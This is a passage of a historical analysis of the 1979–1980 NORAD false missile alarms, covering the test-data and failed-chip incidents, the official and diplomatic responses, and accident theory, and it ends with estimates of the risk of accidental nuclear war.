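### A separate place to test

Brown's first remedy was to forbid anyone to connect the test computer to the main system again without arranging it in advance and warning everyone concerned. He told Carter that this eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. That was optimistic, because the rule worked only if people followed it and if the data could get through only by a deliberate connection.

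The more lasting remedy was the isolated computer that NORAD had already requested. The Air Force built an Off-Site Test Facility in Colorado Springs, away from the mountain. Its computers could do everything the 427M system did, but they had no electrical connection to the live system. GAO put the cost at $16 million. Hart and Goldwater noted that officials approved the project in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The facility began operating on 29 September 1980, almost eleven months after the alarm, and its builders expected to finish it the following March.

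Nobody could explain how a simulated attack had reached the live displays, so engineers who repaired one program or switch might have repaired the wrong one. Moving the simulated attacks to another building closed every route into the displays, including any the engineers had not discovered. Wiener had doubted that safety devices could do much about a danger nobody had recognised, but here the engineers knew what they had to keep out.

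GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not happen again, because testing no longer took place on the live system. That was reasonable for software development, which had caused the alarm, but there were still reasons to run simulated attacks in Cheyenne Mountain. New programs eventually had to run there, on equipment that might differ from the test copy, and crews had to practise at the displays they would use in a war.

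### Brezhnev's complaint

On 14 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message for Carter from Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev wrote that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters. In an excerpt published by the State Department, he expressed particular concern over press reports that nobody had told Carter, Brown or "any responsible officials" about the alarm.

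Hart's question at NORAD suggests that Brezhnev was right about Carter and Brown, but he was wrong about other officials, because senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The Soviet government had certainly read about the alarm in American newspapers, but it is unclear whether its own intelligence services had noticed the aircraft taking off.

Pentagon officials drafted a stiff reply. In a State Department (1979) memorandum of 16 November, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, Marshall Shulman, objected to both the reply and the attitude behind it. False alerts of this kind were not rare, he wrote, and "there is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me." He thought it foolish to look for hidden political motives in the Soviet message, and said Americans would surely be concerned too if they learned that a false alert had sent a dozen Soviet aircraft into the air. He called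 the draft "kindergarten stuff" and asked why the United States had to be "so gratuitously snotty". He suggested telling Brezhnev that his concern was understandable, that the press accounts had been incomplete, and that the safeguards had worked. He also noticed that the procedure for an all-out attack did not include telling the Secretary of State.

Shulman had good grounds for saying that such alerts were not rare. Five weeks earlier, on 3 October, an old coastal radar at Mount Hebo had reported a missile launch when it detected part of a rocket about to fall out of orbit, which also led to a threat assessment conference. NORAD spokesmen later told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. This was an estimate because nobody had kept a record until June 1980.

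Brown told Carter that the incident caused him "real concern", and he ordered a review of the procedures that had launched the fighters and the command post. But he also called it a freak incident and found it reassuring overall, because people had compared the sources of information and reached the right answer in time. In a shorter, more confident summary for Carter, Odom reported Brown's conclusion that the system had been vindicated.

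Shulman lost the argument over the reply. According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved the harsher version by accident and reportedly disliked it, but did not want to reopen the matter. State Department officials also had to consider NATO governments, which were then deciding whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In late November the department briefed the allies on how reliable the controls were and told them, wrongly, that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert.

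A relatively junior official delivered the American answer to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable", insisted that American forces were under "reliable control", and did not respond to his point about errors. On 19 December, shortly before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the embassy replied that the answer was not satisfactory and that the Soviet government had written out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic.

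## The failed chip of June 1980

Less than seven months after a test put a simulated attack on NORAD's displays, a faulty NORAD computer sent false reports of an attack to other command posts. Officers at SAC headquarters and the Pentagon saw Soviet missiles on their displays, while NORAD's own displays stayed clear. NORAD had detected no missiles and did not know it was reporting any. Engineers eventually blamed an integrated circuit, or chip, that cost 46 cents.

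### A test message in the form of a warning

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. Hart and Goldwater found that these messages had the same format as a real warning, with spaces for the numbers of incoming submarine-launched and land-based missiles. The spaces normally held zeros, which meant to SAC that the line was open and nobody was attacking.

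A device called a multiplexer assembled the messages after the warning computers finished their analysis. A chip in the multiplexer began replacing some zeros in these messages with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. The errors appeared at random, in different parts of the messages and at different command posts.

In binary code, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. The suspect chip, a type 74175, stores four bits at a time. A fault in one of its four positions would explain why the false digit was always a 2.

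SAC's bombers turned back if they heard nothing, because planners had assumed that radios would sometimes fail. NORAD's equipment, by contrast, constantly sent blank warning messages in a format where even the smallest error could produce a report of an attack.

### How an error check works

A parity bit is one of the simplest ways to catch such an error. The sender counts the 1s in a message and adds a final bit, 0 or 1, that makes the total even. The receiver counts again and rejects any message with an odd total.

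Suppose the warning computer has found no missiles:

1. It writes the count 000 as 0000 0000 0000. There are no 1s, so the parity bit is 0.
2. The faulty chip changes the count to 0000 0000 0010, or 002, but leaves the parity bit alone.
3. SAC's equipment finds a single 1, which is an odd number, and rejects the message.

Parity would also catch 200, but not 220, because two wrong bits make the total even again. A cyclic redundancy check, which is stronger, treats the message as one long number, divides it by an agreed number and sends the remainder along with the message. Real systems use a special binary arithmetic, but ordinary division by 97 shows the idea. The remainder for 000 is 0. If the count arrives as 220, the receiver calculates a remainder of 26, which doesn't match the 0 that was sent, and so detects the error.

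Either check works only if the sender calculates it before the message reaches the faulty part. If the multiplexer had calculated the parity bit after inserting the 2, the false message would have passed the check. Rejecting a message would have done SAC little harm, since another always followed.

Before June 1980, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. GAO blamed the alarms partly on insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. SAC and the Pentagon could check the warnings against data they received directly from some of the sensors, but an officer had to compare the two displays manually.

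### The night of 3 June

The fault first appeared on 28 May. Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that this incident had lasted six seconds (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Staff recognised it at once as an anomaly and took no action.

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, where officers had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered the alert bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, as his standing instructions required.

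The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay on board. Soon the same display showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference while the four command posts tried to find out where the data were coming from.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all four command posts concluded within minutes of the first report that it was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays at SAC and the Pentagon showed different attacks. A false attack that looked the same on every screen, like the one in November 1979, would have passed two of those three tests.

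The Pentagon's officer then called a threat assessment conference, the next level up, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post, an aircraft called Blue Eagle, prepared for take-off and left the ground after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

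The president's airborne command post also prepared to take off. According to a fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays by the time the aircraft reached its take-off position, and the senior watch officer held it there. The New York Times later reported that missile crews had also gone on higher alert. Brown said the incident lasted about 30 minutes.

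Hart and Goldwater were less satisfied with the half-hour than with the first few minutes. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers recognised the data as false, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. They also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every such case.

### The repeat on 6 June

NORAD's engineers tried to find the fault by running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June. They had also changed a computer program so that it would raise an alarm if the error came back.

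The fault came back at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and Brown told Carter that the new program had not immediately identified it. SAC and the Pentagon received reports of land-based missiles, although the data they received directly from the sensors showed none. Bomber crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. False reports kept arriving while engineers searched for the source, until NORAD switched to a backup computer.

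The response was smaller than before. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, records that officers did not call a threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move. Blue Eagle also stayed on the ground. Even so, crews had started their bombers because of an error that NORAD had been looking for on computers still connected to SAC. The separate test facility that NORAD had wanted was still under construction.

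Brown had found the November alarm reassuring overall. After three alarms in ten days, he told Carter that he considered the situation "to be very serious", according to a National Security Archive posting.

On 12 and 27 June the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new procedures. As the Pacific Command's history for 1980 summarises them, commanders were not to raise the readiness of their forces or move them in response to such data unless the sensors directly confirmed the threat. This applied the lesson of 3 June to the decision to start the bombers' engines. But in a real submarine attack, any time spent comparing displays would reduce the bombers' chance of escaping.

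Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wanted more than new procedures. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, because he thought the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problem alone. He suggested James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, as its head, partly because the job would keep a likely critic of the administration quiet for the summer. He also wanted forces that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD."

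Another paper in the same White House file opposed such a study. Its writer feared that "mathematicians, scientists, and quacks" would turn the system into a circus, and that the study would start debates about the weakness of the command system, "debates we cannot win." The writer seems to have expected the critics to be right. The paper appears in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*.

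### A circuit that would not fail again

Brown reported to Carter on 12 July that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests." Carter put an exclamation mark beside this statement. The National Security Archive points out that Brown's statement seems to conflict with Hart and Goldwater's account, in which NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June.

Both statements can be true. On 6 June engineers reproduced the error in the complete system, and they may later have failed to reproduce it in the circuit alone. An intermittent fault is easy to miss. Three faults occurred in ten days. If they came at random at that rate, a one-day test would have missed the problem about 74 percent of the time and a two-week test less than 2 percent of the time, so the length of NORAD's tests matters.

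Texas Instruments, the Air Force Academy's chemists, a private laboratory in Colorado and Ford Aerospace all ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause of the trouble. Ford Aerospace examined the June failures with help from NORAD's engineers and named the chip as the cause. It had some reason to blame the hardware rather than the software, because it had worked on the software for the communications computers. According to the Pacific Command's history, the circuit "simply wore out" and faulty maintenance was not to blame.

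The chip remains the most likely cause, because all three alarms were traced to the same multiplexer. But engineers also found wiring errors when they checked more than 400 circuits, and they rewired part of the power supply. Any of these faults might have helped cause the chip to fail.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

In the best-known story from these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Robert Gates tells the story in his memoir as he heard it from Brzezinski. Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launch and make sure SAC was getting its aircraft into the air. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time and said the other warning systems showed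 nothing.

Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes in a computer, which points to 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, dates the call to 3 June 1980 without discussing the disagreement.

The June date fits better. The alarm began at 2:26 a.m., about half an hour before the supposed call. The number of missiles reported rose during the night, and the incident lasted long enough for three conversations. In November, the test data reached the live system for only three minutes, and NORAD gave its formal all-clear after eight. Odom was certainly listening in June, as the Archive's later posting quotes his remark about the 3 June conference call, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

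The numbers give a little more support. The November displays showed about 1,400 missiles, not 2,200. The faulty chip could produce only 0s and 2s, so it could have produced 2,200, though the usual examples of the false counts have three digits. It could not have produced 250, so either Brzezinski or Gates misremembered that figure, or it came from somewhere else.

The story may also mix in memories of a third alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that the Pentagon woke Odom himself on 3 October 1979, during the false alarm from the Mount Hebo radar. He told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Odom added in a memorandum that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the duty officer should technically have started a call that included Brzezinski.

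So 3 June 1980 is the more probable date, but not a certain one. Gates published the story second-hand 16 years later, and the cause he gave was that of the November false alarm. The story may also have become more suspenseful as it was retold, since the command posts decided within minutes on 3 June that the warning was false.

### What the auditors found

GAO had been warning about NORAD's computers since 1978. It traced much of the trouble to a decision in 1970, when the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs required NORAD to use the same computers as other military headquarters, as part of a standardisation programme called the Worldwide Military Command and Control System. NORAD had concluded that these computers would not be adequate.

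The standard software was not designed to process data as they arrived. Making it do so cost NORAD almost $3 million a year, nearly a quarter of its software resources. The computers also lacked capacity, and by 1978 NORAD had put off 49 missile warning requirements as a result.

The programme was also badly managed. The work was divided among eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times for the programme office to move from Massachusetts to Colorado. It moved in 1975, but control of most of the contracts stayed in Massachusetts. In 1977 an independent review group recommended a single contracting manager, and the Massachusetts office rejected the idea. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the Air Force took no effective action on GAO's recommendations and accepted the deficient system in September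 1979, two months before the first of the big alarms.

This record makes the alarms less surprising but does not fully explain them. The failed chip was in the communications equipment, and better central computers could still have sent out unchecked messages. The likeliest connection is that programmers spent so much effort making unsuitable machines work that they had less time to add and test checks. GAO did not demonstrate this, and in 1985 it attributed the false warnings to the bad chip and lax test procedures.

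Hart and Goldwater also blamed the rules for buying government computers. NORAD had to follow the same procedures as an office buying a computer for payroll, and an upgrade took five to seven years. They wanted Congress to exempt the warning system. GAO disagreed, calculating that the purchasing stage for the 427M computers had taken 34 months, which was normal, while installing and programming them would take 121 months instead of the usual 30.

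GAO was reporting to Representative Jack Brooks, for whom the purchasing law was named, but the month counts are hard to dispute. They show that buying the computers did not cause most of this delay. They are weaker evidence about the senators' general complaint, because NORAD had been told which computers to use and never went through the ordinary process of choosing its own.

### What was fixed by 1985

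NORAD replaced the blank warnings with test messages that showed only the state of the line. This was the most important repair, because a stray 2 in such a message could not look like a missile, even if the engineers had blamed the wrong chip.

They also added parity and cyclic redundancy checks, and a program that checked that each message left the system as it had entered. A new display showed NORAD's officers what they were sending, and an alarm sounded if a message reported missiles. As an interim measure after 3 June, officers kept a secure telephone line open between the command posts so they could overrule false computer data by voice.

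Other weaknesses lasted longer. GAO had called for a power supply that would keep the computers running through an interruption, but according to its September 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the command centre would not have one until November. Parts were becoming obsolete, programs were difficult to change, and false events continued. NORAD's computers still did not process data in the same way as those of other commands. Officers relied on comparing them, and if two screens disagreed, the cause might be a fault or only a difference between the programs. In 1981 NORAD had expected to replace the missile warning computers by 1988, but in 1985 GAO expected no modern equipment before 1992.

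## Why the alarms did not lead to war

Engineers could repair a fault only after it had caused trouble. Until then, the United States depended on duty officers to recognise false alarms, and in every known case they did. Officers dismissed the alarms caused by the Moon, the 1979 test data and the failed chip in much the same way, although the causes had little in common.

### How officers checked an alarm

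An officer who saw missiles on his display checked for them in data that had arrived by another route. Engineers had studied this kind of cross-check for years. In *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, Turner (1969) analysed how to combine the outputs of several warning systems and how doing so affected false warnings and warning time.

The officer could also telephone another command post, as SAC's staff did on 3 June 1980. If the evidence was still unclear, the conference calls brought in people with more authority. According to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), NORAD rated its confidence in a threat as high or low, depending on how many separate sensor systems had confirmed it. Only a high rating would lead to a missile attack conference with the president.

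Officers also considered whether an attack made sense at that moment. They could doubt one more easily in a quiet week than during a confrontation over Berlin.

During the alarms, SAC took only steps it could reverse. Hart and Goldwater called it prudent to send the crews to their bombers. They stressed that many more steps, all under senior civilian and military leaders, lay between starting an engine and attacking the Soviet Union. Crews could shut the engines down, as they did twice that June. Missiles have no such halfway stage, so this part of the safeguard protected only against mistakes with bombers.

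The senators also asked whether one command should both judge an attack and respond to it. Nobody they questioned wanted to combine the two jobs, and the senators recommended keeping them separate. This made sense because a commander who might lose his bombers on the ground has a strong reason to assume an attack is real.

### How many alarms there were

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months:

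| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Some of the routine calls had nothing to do with missiles, because officers also held one whenever a change in a sensor's position or set-up might produce odd readings.

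Two of the four threat assessment conferences dealt with the false attacks of November 1979 and 3 June 1980, and another with the falling rocket that the Mount Hebo radar mistook for a missile. The other followed a real launch on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, when Soviet forces on a training exercise fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that launches from there were not unusual, but that the "fan" of one missile's track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

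Campbell's *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (1985) counts five threat assessment conferences because it includes 6 June 1980, when officers did not call one.

Researchers later obtained NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. Barrett and colleagues list 999 conferences on possible threats, between 43 and 255 a year, and six threat assessment conferences, with either none or two each year. Officers therefore discussed a possible threat nearly three times a week on average, and there was about one threat assessment conference for every 170 of these discussions.

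These counts reflect the officers' workload more than the danger. In June 1980, for example, the Pentagon's duty officer convened the higher-level conference to close an incident that everyone already thought was a false alarm. Handling so many alarms probably made officers good at spotting false ones, but it may also have led them to expect that the next alarm would be false.

### Why a crisis makes an alarm harder to dismiss

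How seriously an officer should take an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system produces three serious false alarms a year and the yearly chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 years there would be about 3,000 false alarms and one real alarm, so about one alarm in 3,000 would be real.

If a month-long crisis carries a 1 in 10 chance of attack, and the equipment still produces a false alarm every four months on average, ten such crises would bring an average of one real alarm and two and a half false ones. About two in seven alarms would then be real.

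The officers then look at a second sensor, which shows nothing. If that sensor would miss a real attack only once in 1,000 times, the chances fall as follows:

| | Calm year | One-month crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected false alarms | 3 | 0.25 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1 in 3,000 | 2 in 7 |
| Chance after the second sensor shows nothing | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 2,500 |

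The second sensor is equally reliable in both columns. But in the crisis, checking it leaves the officers only about as doubtful as they would have been in a calm year without checking anything.

A crisis could also weaken the check. Bruce Blair, quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), explained that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the judgement of whether the Soviet Union was likely to attack. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. If intelligence officers already expected an attack, a false alarm from one satellite or radar could be the second sign.

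This rule has some logic, since a crisis makes an attack more likely. But in the example, an alarm during the crisis is still false five times out of seven, so it is a poor basis for high confidence.

Blair added that NORAD had come to fear sabotage and jamming so much that, in a nuclear crisis, it would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. If an attacker would disable the second sensor half the time, and officers could not tell a disabled sensor from a working one that had detected nothing, a blank screen would lower the chance that the alarm was real only from 2 in 7 to 1 in 6.

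Crises also increase the number of ambiguous reports, which can seem to confirm one another. Campbell gives the example of the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, after Moscow had hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. The American command in Europe received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, 100 Soviet-built fighters over Syria, a downed British bomber and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. Campbell thinks it "highly probable" that NORAD would have raised the alert if it had existed then. His conclusion is a guess, but each report would have been easier to dismiss by itself.

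### Brown's case for human safeguards

Harold Brown thought the officers' record justified confidence in them. On 13 June 1980, a week after the last of that summer's alarms, he sent Carter suggested answers to press questions. According to the National Security Archive, he wrote that "human safeguards" ensured there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Time magazine's fuller quotation limits this assurance to actions "based on ambiguous computer information."

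Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance as secretary of state, gave Soviet ambassador Dobrynin the same assurance three days later. He said the "interposition of human judgment" would keep false signals from creating a danger of war.

In July, Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, so the country had to keep trusting "the human element".

Hart and Goldwater agreed with him about June 1980, writing that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. An opinion article in Warrior Maven that defends land-based missiles relies on their report to call claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". Its author adds that nobody he had spoken to in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars knew of a president being asked to consider a launch.

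This is strong evidence about those particular alarms, but it does not justify saying "no chance", because the officers rarely faced serious tests. If they had a 1 in 10 chance of misjudging each threat assessment conference, they would still have had a 53 percent chance of getting all six right. The 999 lower-level calls are a larger sample, but most were probably much easier.

The people were not perfectly reliable either. Campbell reports that about 115,000 Americans had duties closely connected with nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s, and that the armed forces removed about 5,000 a year as unsuitable. Drug abuse accounted for 1,970 of the removals in 1975. The screening evidently worked, but those removed had already been serving in these posts.

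Brown could speak only for the American side. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether a false alert might set off a "chain reaction" in which Soviet officers would detect American preparations and begin their own. One official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

### Normal accidents

Scott Sagan, the Stanford political scientist who studied the false warnings of 1962, also examined those of 1979 and 1980 in *The Limits of Safety*. He was much less impressed than Brown. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed a theory of accidents in complicated technology after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979.

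In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that a system is dangerous when its parts interact in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see, and it is also tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, each step leads so quickly to the next that people have little time to intervene. Perrow thought a system with both features would sooner or later have a serious accident even if everyone working in it was competent, so he called these accidents normal.

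Adding safeguards may not help, because a safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Safeguards contributed to several of the American alarms. In 1961, because the communication lines had duplicates, officers suspected an attack when all the lines failed together. The false attack of 1979 came from a test meant to make new software safe to use, and the faulty chip caused false alarms through messages meant to check the lines.

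In another case, in February 1971, an operator at NORAD accidentally sent out an emergency message ordering radio and television stations off the air, according to Campbell. The message carried that day's correct code, which was meant to prove that a message was genuine. NORAD took 40 minutes to find and send the proper code to cancel it. The message went to broadcasters, not to missile crews, but the codes made the mistake more convincing and delayed the correction.

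Sagan also thought that lucky timing had mattered. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if Soviet missile tests or serious political tension had coincided with a false alarm. For example, if the Soviet submarine missiles that led to the March 1980 conference had flown eleven weeks later, during the chip failure of 3 June, SAC's officers would have seen submarine missiles on NORAD's display and real launches in the satellite data.

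Such an overlap is not necessarily very unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union fires 500 missiles a year in tests and exercises, and that officers need ten minutes to identify each one as harmless. A half-hour false alarm would overlap with one of these ten-minute periods about 4 percent of the time. Most overlaps would still do no harm, because a single test missile heading for Siberia does not look like an attack on Washington.

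Sagan also complained that organisations learn badly. He thought the alarms were symptoms of deeper problems in how parts of the command system were designed, but officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a person who had loaded the wrong tape, and had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

### The reply from high-reliability theory

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked why some dangerous organisations fail so rarely. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the electricity industry, and found that people there made safety a priority, checked one another's work, trained constantly and gave those closest to a problem the authority to deal with it. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory. Sagan's book tested it against Perrow's theory and concluded that the history of American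 nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's better.

The warning system had several of the features the Berkeley group described. Four command posts checked one another, and their officers practised on possible threats almost every other day. They also learned from experience. NORAD sent up ten or more interceptors in November 1979 but none in June 1980. Blair found that failures in the warning system continued after 1980 but did not set off alert measures.

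The evidence on whether NORAD learned from its false alarms is mixed. Seven months after the false alarm of November 1979, it was still running tests on computers connected to SAC.

The two theories can explain the same facts. Campbell writes that small amounts of jamming could paralyse SAGE, the bomber defence network, if its operators followed the rule book exactly. The operators solved the problem through informal agreements that never appeared in official reports. High-reliability theorists would see this as skilled people adapting to an imperfect system. Perrow could answer that the system's designers no longer knew how it worked, so they could not predict what it would do in an emergency.

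Perrow and Sagan explain more convincingly why faults kept appearing in unexpected places, while the high-reliability view better explains how quickly officers dealt with them. Neither view reliably predicts what would happen if a false alarm came during a grave crisis. The closest American example, the false report of an attack on Tampa in October 1962, was a much easier test because it involved only one missile.

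General Lee Butler, who took command of SAC in 1991, gave people less credit. Perkins quotes him as saying that the world had escaped a nuclear holocaust "by some combination of skill, luck, and divine intervention". Butler suspected that divine intervention had contributed most.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The most famous test of human judgement came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that an American missile had been launched, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rockets.

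Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. His reasoning was much like that of the American officers. A retired Soviet general confirmed in the 1990s that the alarm had happened, but the evidence for what Petrov thought and how sure he felt comes largely from interviews he gave years afterwards. How much depended on him is also uncertain, because if he had reported an attack, other officers and the country's leaders would still have had to decide what to do. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that went no further.

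A later alarm did reach a national leader. On 25 January 1995, a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to Russian radar operators like an American submarine missile. Perkins, summarising Eric Schlosser's account, writes that officers notified President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a launch. Eight minutes into the twelve-minute limit for deciding, they found that the rocket was moving away from Russia. This happened even though relations between Moscow and Washington were good, so the clean American record of keeping false alarms from the president is weak evidence of the risk on the Russian side.

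### Estimates of the risk

An accidental nuclear war has never happened, so researchers cannot estimate its likelihood from past frequency. A study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compares four other approaches: historical case studies, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory. In the chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman explains that this method estimates the risk of an unprecedented event by analysing the sequences of smaller events that could lead to it. Engineers use it for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, but he warns that it is hard to apply to nuclear deterrence.

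In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) analyzed NORAD's data, assuming that both sides would launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

A simplified calculation shows how such a high figure can arise. If officers resolve an ambiguous alarm in *y* minutes on average, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is

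e^(−*w*/*y*).

Barrett and colleagues take 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*, the average time needed to resolve an alarm. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, a 30-day crisis would bring about 12 alarms. If leaders have 15 minutes to decide, the chance that at least one alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is about 15 percent. With ten minutes it is 49 percent, and with five it is 94 percent. Missiles that arrive sooner leave leaders less time to decide, which makes false alarms more dangerous even if the sensors are no worse.

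An unresolved alarm is still not a war. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often a crisis would occur, so nobody can read their result as a yearly risk. Barrett and colleagues tried to fill this gap for the United States and Russia together. Their main assumptions were:

- False alarms continued at the rates of 1977 to 1983, and the Russian system worked much like the American one.
- A crisis as serious as that of 1962 most probably occurs once in 50 years and lasts between 13 and 30 days.
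- In a crisis, one unresolved alarm can be enough to reach the leaders.
- Leaders who receive a convincing false warning may launch. In a crisis, every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

They drew values at random from these ranges 10,000 times. The median result was a 0.9 percent yearly chance that one country would launch because of a false warning. The average was higher, at 2 percent, because a few combinations gave very high risks. When they assumed that a mistaken launch could not happen in calm periods, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

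The assumption about leaders is the weakest. It amounts to a 50 percent chance of a launch in a crisis, a figure that reflects a lack of evidence rather than evidence that leaders are reckless. For calm periods, the model uses the only available case, the Norwegian rocket. With no other evidence, the estimated chance that the next warning leads to a launch is 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of earlier warnings that did not. Yeltsin's restraint therefore lowers the estimate only from one in two to one in three.

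The same rule can be used to estimate the chance that a serious alarm goes up to the leaders, and under it, halving the number of alarms barely lowers the estimated risk. Suppose the two countries have had 60 serious alarms in 37 years and none went up to the leaders. The rule gives the next one a 1 in 62 chance of doing so. At 1.6 alarms a year, and a one-third chance of a launch if an alarm reaches the leaders, the risk is about 0.9 percent a year. With only 30 alarms in the same period, it would still be about 0.8 percent, because there would also be half as much evidence that alarms stop before reaching the leaders. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that fewer false alarms reduced their estimate less than proportionately.

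Other estimates cover more than false alarms. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren, 2018) also includes crises that lead directly to nuclear war and conventional wars that turn nuclear. It puts the expected chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year if the risk was constant. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate a chance of about 0.38 percent a year of nuclear war between the two countries from any cause.

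| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | A false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack | About 50% in a lengthy crisis |
| Barrett and colleagues, all periods | US or Russian launch on a false warning | 0.02% to 7% a year, median 0.9% |
| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | The same | 0.001% to 5% a year, median 0.3% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war by three routes | Over 50% in 66 years |
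| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war from any cause | About 0.38% a year |

The second row's median for false warnings alone is more than twice the last row's figure for all causes combined. Both could be roughly right only if the true risk were towards the lower end of Barrett and colleagues' range. Forecasters and experts may also be judging from the absence of a war so far, while a risk model adds up the ways one could begin.

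More recent work does not settle the matter. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is about the deliberate use of nuclear weapons, on which false-alarm records offer little help. It quotes former secretary of state Antony Blinken on the danger that the chance of Russian nuclear use might rise "from 5 to 15 per cent".

Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give less weight to their exact values than to ranges and trends. One trend was that the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because officers would have more time to identify a false alarm. Even if only one country did so, the risk fell to 0.5 percent.
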